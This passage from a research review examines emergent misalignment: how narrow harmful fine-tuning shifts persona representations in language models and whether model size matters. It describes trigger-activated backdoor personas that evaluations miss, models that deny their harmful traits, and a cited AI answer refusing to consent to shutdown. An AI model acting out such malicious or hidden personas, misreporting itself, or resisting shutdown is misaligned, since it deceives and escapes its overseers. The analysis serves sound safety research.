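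The contrast between the two datasets is probably overstated. Wang and colleagues, who created the wrong-advice data, found that it made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and Turner and colleagues found the same for bad medical advice in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Su and colleagues defined misalignment narrowly, as malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so they may have missed milder changes. A model turning malicious is also less surprising after training on openly malicious answers than on insecure code. But the preserved knowledge scores don't depend on the comparison with wrong advice. They show that a model's character can change substantially while its general knowledge stays the same, so evidence that larger models forget less does not imply that their characters are more stable.

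Su and colleagues also trained models to act out a character only when a prompt contained a trigger word or phrase. The models behaved almost normally without the trigger and showed the trait strongly with it. An evaluation without the trigger would have missed the change.

### Evidence against a single persona

The ten features in GPT-4o already suggested more than one persona. Wang and colleagues found that training on obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. Training on insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. No single feature reproduced the full behavior of any model trained on harmful data.

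*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) challenges the idea of a common direction more directly. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the misalignment directions produced by medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while those produced by medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. These results would be very surprising if both datasets had simply strengthened the same persona.

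Format may explain part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code, the cosine between the directions for the original and rewritten versions was only 0.46 in a Qwen model of the same size. Reformatting datasets this way also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A direction computed from a model's answers can therefore reflect their style as well as their malice, so two models could share a persona and still have quite different measured directions.

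Li and colleagues also found that prompts closer to the training data, as measured by the original model's activations, drew more harmful answers after training. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and data. When they instead told the original models to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another. They conclude that narrow training does not switch a model to a general evil persona. Their results rule out a switch that affects all prompts equally, but are compatible with a shared direction, because training can move one direction and still change some answers more than others, depending on how strongly each prompt activates it.

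Other attempts to count the personas disagree, and the number found depends partly on the method. A draft study by the LessWrong user Megasilverfist found three clusters of misalignment directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The medical cluster was almost at right angles to the one for profanity and malice. But the draft also describes a dominant shared component, and its profanity and malice directions could steer models trained on harmful advice, which fits poorly with fully separate mechanisms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used another method of comparing activations and found one feature that controlled several kinds of misbehavior in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. That feature's cosine similarity with a known persona direction was only 0.17.

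A model's description of itself can also conflict with its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (April 2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko gave descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system to six versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked each version which system it resembled more. They also recorded how often at least one of ten answers to a question was harmful.

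| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models in the bottom three rows also tended to reject their own harmful answers. When the insecure-code model had to choose between its real answer and an invented alternative, it picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% when it was harmful. Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behavior and for self-description were nearly at right angles in every version, so training could change one without changing the other.

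These results show that harmful training can change a model's conduct without changing how it describes itself. They are weaker evidence against a malicious persona, because a deceptive character might well claim to be harmless. The same study also supports some sharing across versions, since a classifier trained to detect harmful behavior from one version's activations worked well on the others.

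Costa and Vicente suggest in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that harmful training may damage a model's general ability to represent characters, as well as strengthening one character. They had four large models answer a questionnaire about moral values in the roles of 100 people. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. In all four models, repeated answers in the same role also became less consistent after either kind of training, especially after insecure code.

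They then measured how many directions distinguished 1,000 characters in the activations of Qwen3-235B, using the participation ratio:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances).

Each variance is measured along one independent direction. If the characters vary equally along four directions, the ratio is 4. If one direction has nine times the variance of each of the other three, the ratio falls to about 1.7. Moving every character the same distance toward malice would not change the ratio. In the model's final layer, the ratio fell 10.5% after insecure-code training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure-code training. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only half a percentage point.

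This suggests that training did more than move the characters along a single direction, at least near the output. Some of the damage probably came from further training in general, since Qwen3's answers to open questions became less coherent after training on secure code than after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on MMLU in any of the four models. If their interpretation is right, harmful training can weaken a model's ability to play varied characters while leaving its general knowledge largely intact. The shared-abstraction account predicts this kind of selective loss when an ability uses the concept that training has moved.

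### Control, use and model size

Steering can show that a direction controls behavior without showing that a misaligned model relies on it. Vetter and colleagues found that the features that rose most in training were no better than others at causing misalignment. In two of their models, weakening the feature that caused the most misalignment when strengthened did not reliably remove the misalignment. Removing a direction from a model that is already misaligned is a more direct test. When Nadaf did this with the persona directions, misalignment fell by 36%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

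Steering says even less about whether a persona affects more behaviors in larger models. Researchers usually choose the steering strength separately for each model, so a persona with weak influence can look as powerful as one with strong influence once they steer harder. The four models that Vetter and colleagues tested might seem to show an effect of size:

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate |
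|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |

But 19 of the 46 points of that rise occur between 7 and 9 billion parameters, where the models differ in family much more than in size. The other 27 points occur between two generations of Gemma. The larger Gemma's autoencoder also had twice as many features, so it may have separated the evil persona more cleanly from other concepts.

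The other internal studies offer even less comparison across model sizes. Nadaf tested one model with 14 billion parameters, and Haseeb and Tahir tested one with 3 billion. Costa and Vicente examined activations only in Qwen3-235B, and OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of GPT-4o and o3-mini. Together, these studies make it likely that harmful training moves representations that many behaviors share, in both small and large models. That would explain why a larger model might be no safer from trait shifts, but not why it would be more susceptible.

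## Whether larger models share more of their representations

People usually explain why larger models would be more susceptible to trait shifts by assuming that larger models organize more of their behavior around shared concepts. Researchers seldom test this assumption, and at first the opposite seems more likely.

### Why more room might bring more sharing

Sharing a representation across behaviors saves storage. Suppose 40 behaviors each need a representation of malice that takes 1,000 bits. Separate copies would take 40,000 bits, while a single copy with a 50-bit link to each behavior would take 3,000. This saving matters most in a small model, so if models share because they lack room, small models should share more than large ones.

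The usual reply is that models learn abstractions because abstractions predict well. If each of the 40 behaviors comes with 10 examples, a separate representation for each learns from 10 examples, while a shared one learns from all 400. Errors due to chance typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so those errors would be about six times smaller in the shared representation. Extra storage doesn't add examples, so a large model benefits from sharing for the same reason.

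This explains why sharing would survive in a large model, but not why it would increase. The reply can explain an increase only if large models keep abstractions that small models don't. Huang and colleagues found that small networks use their capacity for the features that reduce average error most. Recognizing parody, for example, helps only with the few documents that are parodies, so a small model might do better to use that capacity for grammar.

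However, a concept that serves 40 behaviors is useful whenever any of them comes up, so a small model should learn it before more specialized concepts. The reply therefore works best for abstract concepts that are rarely needed. A persona that influences much of a model's behavior may not be one of them.

Huang and colleagues tested the reply on made-up tasks such as comparing numbers, so applying it to personas is an inference. Some evidence weighs against it, because directions for character traits can appear very early in pretraining and training on bad advice can misalign even very small models. Crude villains are apparently common enough in text for small models to learn. A subtler character, such as a programmer who quietly sabotages a client's code, might require a larger model.

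### Abstract, widely used and easy to move

"Sharing more" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

| A concept is | if | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| More abstract | It is active on inputs with less in common on the surface | Compare the features active on a text and its translation |
| More widely used | More behaviors depend on it | Remove it and see which behaviors change |
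| Easier to move | The same training shifts it further | Measure the shift after models learn the same data equally well |

A representation can have one of these properties without the others. A feature for sarcasm that responds to ten languages is quite abstract, but if the model uses it only to understand sarcastic remarks, changing it would affect few answers. A tendency to reply in English is much less abstract but affects almost every answer. A concept can also be abstract and widely used but hardly change during further training, because the new data have little to do with it.

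Larger models would turn malicious more readily only if the malicious persona were more widely used in them or easier to move. Most comparisons across model sizes measure abstraction. Greater abstraction isn't enough by itself, although it could contribute by connecting insecure code with other kinds of harm.

### Training examples that influence small and large models

The best-known comparison uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a given text. For a training text z and an answer q, the estimate is roughly

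influence ≈ ⟨∇log p(q), (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇log p(z)⟩.

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a text, G describes how strongly each parameter change affects predictions on the training data, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that limits how far the parameters move. Without the middle factor, the formula is the inner product of two gradients from the first section. The middle factor shrinks the parts of an update that would disturb many other predictions. For example, if both gradients are (1, 1), their inner product is 2, but if the middle factor divides the first entry by 100 and leaves the second unchanged, the influence is 1.01.

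This amounts to training on the new text with a penalty that, much like replay, limits changes to the old predictions. Narrow training usually has no such penalty, so influence scores may understate how much it changes a widely used concept.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with this answer. One described Anglican churches that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the answer but had similar themes. In the first, from a novel, a spaceship's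 computer seems lonely and asks its crew to stay. In another, a man struggles to survive in a desert.

The paper displays pairs of influential texts for other questions too:

| Question or task | Text for the 810-million model | Influence | Text for the 52-billion model | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke answer about Canada's prime minister | Praise for the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | 2.570 | Satire about Brexit | 0.096 |
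| Whether an AI should trade safety for helpfulness | Comment containing "race to the bottom" | 0.681 | Designing an AI agent's objectives | 0.126 |
| Arithmetic problem about selling clips | Lawsuit about elevator clips | 0.411 | Calculating average numbers of friends | 0.081 |
| Search algorithm with disguised variable names | Text repeating A, B and C | 0.149 | The same algorithm in another programming language | 0.015 |
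| How economists measure inflation | Economics text naming the right index | 0.122 | Economics text naming the right index | 0.055 |

In the last row, where the question was simple and factual, the smaller model also drew on relevant text. In the other rows, the texts the larger model drew on are related by theme, which is good evidence that it represents the answers more abstractly.

The influence scores tell a different story about how easily the models move. A score of 2.570 means that one more copy of the text would make the whole answer about 13 times more probable, while a score of 0.096 means about 10% more probable. In every row, the displayed text has less influence on the larger model. The scores depend on approximations that may suit some models better than others, and the displayed texts were not always the top-ranked ones, so this is only a rough comparison. But it gives no sign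 that a single example moves a larger model further. (Thousands of examples that push the same way could still move it a long way.)

Grosse and colleagues also took the ten most influential English texts for each of two questions and measured their influence on the same questions and answers translated into Korean and Turkish. The influence was negligible in the model with 810 million parameters and rose gradually across those with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion. This result comes closest to showing that gradient overlap between superficially different inputs grows with model size. However, the smallest model probably knew too little Korean or Turkish to share concepts between those languages and English.

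The other tests have a similar problem. A further-trained assistant model wrote many of the answers, but the influence scores came from pretrained models. A small pretrained model might never have produced such an answer, and its gradient may depend mostly on surprising words like "Nickelback". The researchers also searched only part of the pretraining data and considered only some of the models' parameters.

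Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions often fail to predict what happens when someone retrains a network, and that they probably miss large reorganizations of its representations. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most settings they tested. One reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't always correspond to a change in its behavior.

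### Features shared between languages

Translation tests abstraction more directly, because a sentence and its translation can have the same meaning with no words in common. In 2025, Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and other features then put the answer into the right language.

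The researchers also measured sharing on longer passages. They divided the number of features active on both a paragraph and its translation by the number active on either. If 60 features are active in English, 60 in Chinese and 30 in both, the result is 30/90, or 33%. Haiku shared more than twice as much between languages as a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large between English and Chinese, which use different scripts.

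This is probably the clearest evidence for the premise, but it compares only two models, which may differ in more than size. The amount of training data could matter as much. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained on up to 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. Their representations of the same concepts matched more closely when the models had trained on more text. If Haiku had more training data than the smaller model, that could explain some of the difference.

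Differences between model families can also be much larger than differences between sizes. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five models solve school mathematics problems in six languages and measured what share of the features active in one language were also active in another.

| Model | Parameters | Features shared between languages |
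|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | From 11–15% in earlier layers to 50–62% in later ones |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | Nearly the same as Qwen3-4B |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 4–6% |

Bogdanov and Huang conclude that architecture matters more than scale. The two Qwen models differ in size by a factor of only 2.4, so a slow trend could easily go undetected. The two models with the least sharing also solved the fewest problems in all six languages, about 60 each compared with 137 to 202 for the others. Their autoencoders therefore had less data to learn from, which may explain some of the difference in sharing. Even so, researchers who compared a small Gemma model with a larger Llama model could easily conclude that sharing falls with size.

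They also tested whether the shared features did the same job in each language by swapping their values between languages and measuring how much the model's next prediction changed. A modified autoencoder, trained to respond alike to the same problem in every language, showed more similar patterns of activity in nearly every layer. But swapping its features disrupted predictions less in only 7 of 17 Llama layers and none of the 16 Gemma layers. Similar activity is therefore weak evidence that a model uses features in the same way across languages.

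*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) gives better evidence that models use shared features. In two models with 8 billion parameters, it identified features for concepts such as tense and grammatical number that many languages shared. When the researchers removed only those features, classifiers that had detected the concepts did little better than guessing in every language. The experiment shows that the shared features carried the information, but not that they would have mattered less in a smaller model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports features shared by 9 to 15 languages in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so sharing between languages doesn't require a very large model.

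### Whether models converge as they grow

Other research compares different models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. If the hypothesis is true, independently trained models would learn the same abstractions, which would support the idea that models learn abstractions because they are useful for prediction.

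*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that much of the evidence for convergence came from how researchers measured it. One common measure, linear CKA, scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1. With a limited number of test items, even unrelated representations score above zero, and the score rises as the models get wider. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 24-layer models have 576 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to have a good match by chance.

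To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the test items, so that one model's activations for an image no longer lined up with the other's activations for the matching caption. They took as the chance level a score that shuffled data rarely exceeded, and calculated

corrected score = (observed score − chance level) / (1 − chance level),

with any negative result set to zero. Suppose two small models score 0.30 with a chance level of 0.16, and two large ones score 0.50 with a chance level of 0.40. The raw score has risen considerably, but the corrected score is 0.17 in both cases.

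They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with model size. A different measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both models, kept a correlation of about 0.85. As models become more capable, they therefore become more similar in which items they place closest together, but not in how far apart they place them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two measures also differ in what they compare, so it isn't obvious how to interpret the contrast.

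Agreement between models is also different from sharing within a model. Two large models could have identical representations in which insecure code and criminal advice share nothing. Raw similarity scores can also rise with width and depth even when nothing else has changed, so anyone who uses them to compare sharing in small and large models needs a similar correction.

### Whether data affect small and large models alike

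Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that a change in training data usually affects small and large language models similarly. If larger models generalized in a fundamentally different way, the effects should differ. They trained models with about 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. They measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the collections that helped the small models also helped the largest.

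The losses of smaller models generally correlated with those of the largest model. The correlation was high even for models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation than the largest. (An appendix gives 80 million parameters and 85 times less computation for what seems to be the same comparison.) On two tests, small models correlated highly with the largest even though the small models' answers were no better than guesses.

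The correlation was consistently high on four of the six test sets and weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. It was weakest for the smallest models, which used 370 times less computation than the largest. Small and large models also matched less reliably on individual questions. They agreed on the great majority of examples in HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings for short passages, but on far fewer in SQuAD.

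Khaddaj and colleagues also used small image classifiers to estimate how each training image would affect a large one. For classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.21 when the estimates came from the large classifier itself, and at least 0.19 when they came from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller. The small classifiers therefore predicted the effects nearly as well as the large one did, though none predicted them very well.

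These results seem to conflict with those of Grosse and colleagues, who found that the influential texts differed greatly between small and large models. But the largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained is slightly smaller than the smallest one that Grosse and colleagues describe, so thematic generalization could still appear at larger sizes. The two groups also studied different effects. Khaddaj and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with scientific papers, which changes a model's vocabulary, style and general knowledge, all of which models of any size need. Grosse and colleagues studied a far more specific effect, that of a single text on an answer about being shut down.

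The correlation could also be high even if side effects were much larger in large models. If three changes in the data raise a small model's loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a large model's by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the correlation is perfect even though every effect is five times as large in the large model. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that scale completely changes what models learn from data, at least below a billion parameters, but their results are weaker evidence about how much narrow training would change a persona.

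### Whether larger models separate personas more cleanly

One writer on an online forum has proposed a different reason why larger models would be more susceptible. The writer suggests that scale separates the representations of aligned and misaligned personas more cleanly, so even a small update can switch a model from one to the other. This explanation doesn't require larger models to share more of their representations.

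It isn't clear that cleaner separation would have this effect. Suppose a model's activations form one cluster when it speaks as a helpful assistant and another when it speaks as a villain. Let each cluster have a spread of 1 (its standard deviation), and let D be the distance between their centers. If the clusters are bell-shaped and equally common, and training shifts the activations a distance x from the assistant toward the villain, the log-odds that they belong to the villain are

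D × x − D²/2.

| Distance between personas | Log-odds before training | Log-odds after a shift of 1 | Shift needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −50 | −40 | 5 |

With clean separation, each unit of shift changes the log-odds five times as much, but the activations also have to move five times as far. A shift of 1 gives the villain even odds in the first model and almost no chance in the second. Gradient descent might make up the difference. If the training data fit the villain, the gradient is steeper when the personas are further apart, so each step would move the activations roughly five times as far and the two models would need about the same number of steps. Separation alone therefore doesn't make the switch easier. For the argument to work, there must be some other reason that the same data would affect a larger model more strongly. One possibility is that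 larger models are better at recognizing harmful intent.

A test could start with a family of models that differ in size but share the same pretraining data. Before any harmful training, researchers would prompt each model to play helpful and malicious characters and measure the distance between the two resulting clusters of activations relative to their spread. They would then train every model on the same harmful data to the same level of skill, with a learning rate tuned for each size, and record how far the activations moved and how often the answers were malicious. If the argument is right, models with cleaner separation should need a smaller parameter change to reach a given rate of malicious answers. The argument is wrong if separation increases with size but the required change does not shrink.

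Even a positive result could have other causes, because model size affects more than separation. A stronger test would hold model size fixed and vary the separation, for instance by pretraining one copy of a model on stories that label the villains and another on the same stories without labels. If the labeled copy formed cleaner clusters and then turned malicious after a smaller update, separation would be the likely reason.
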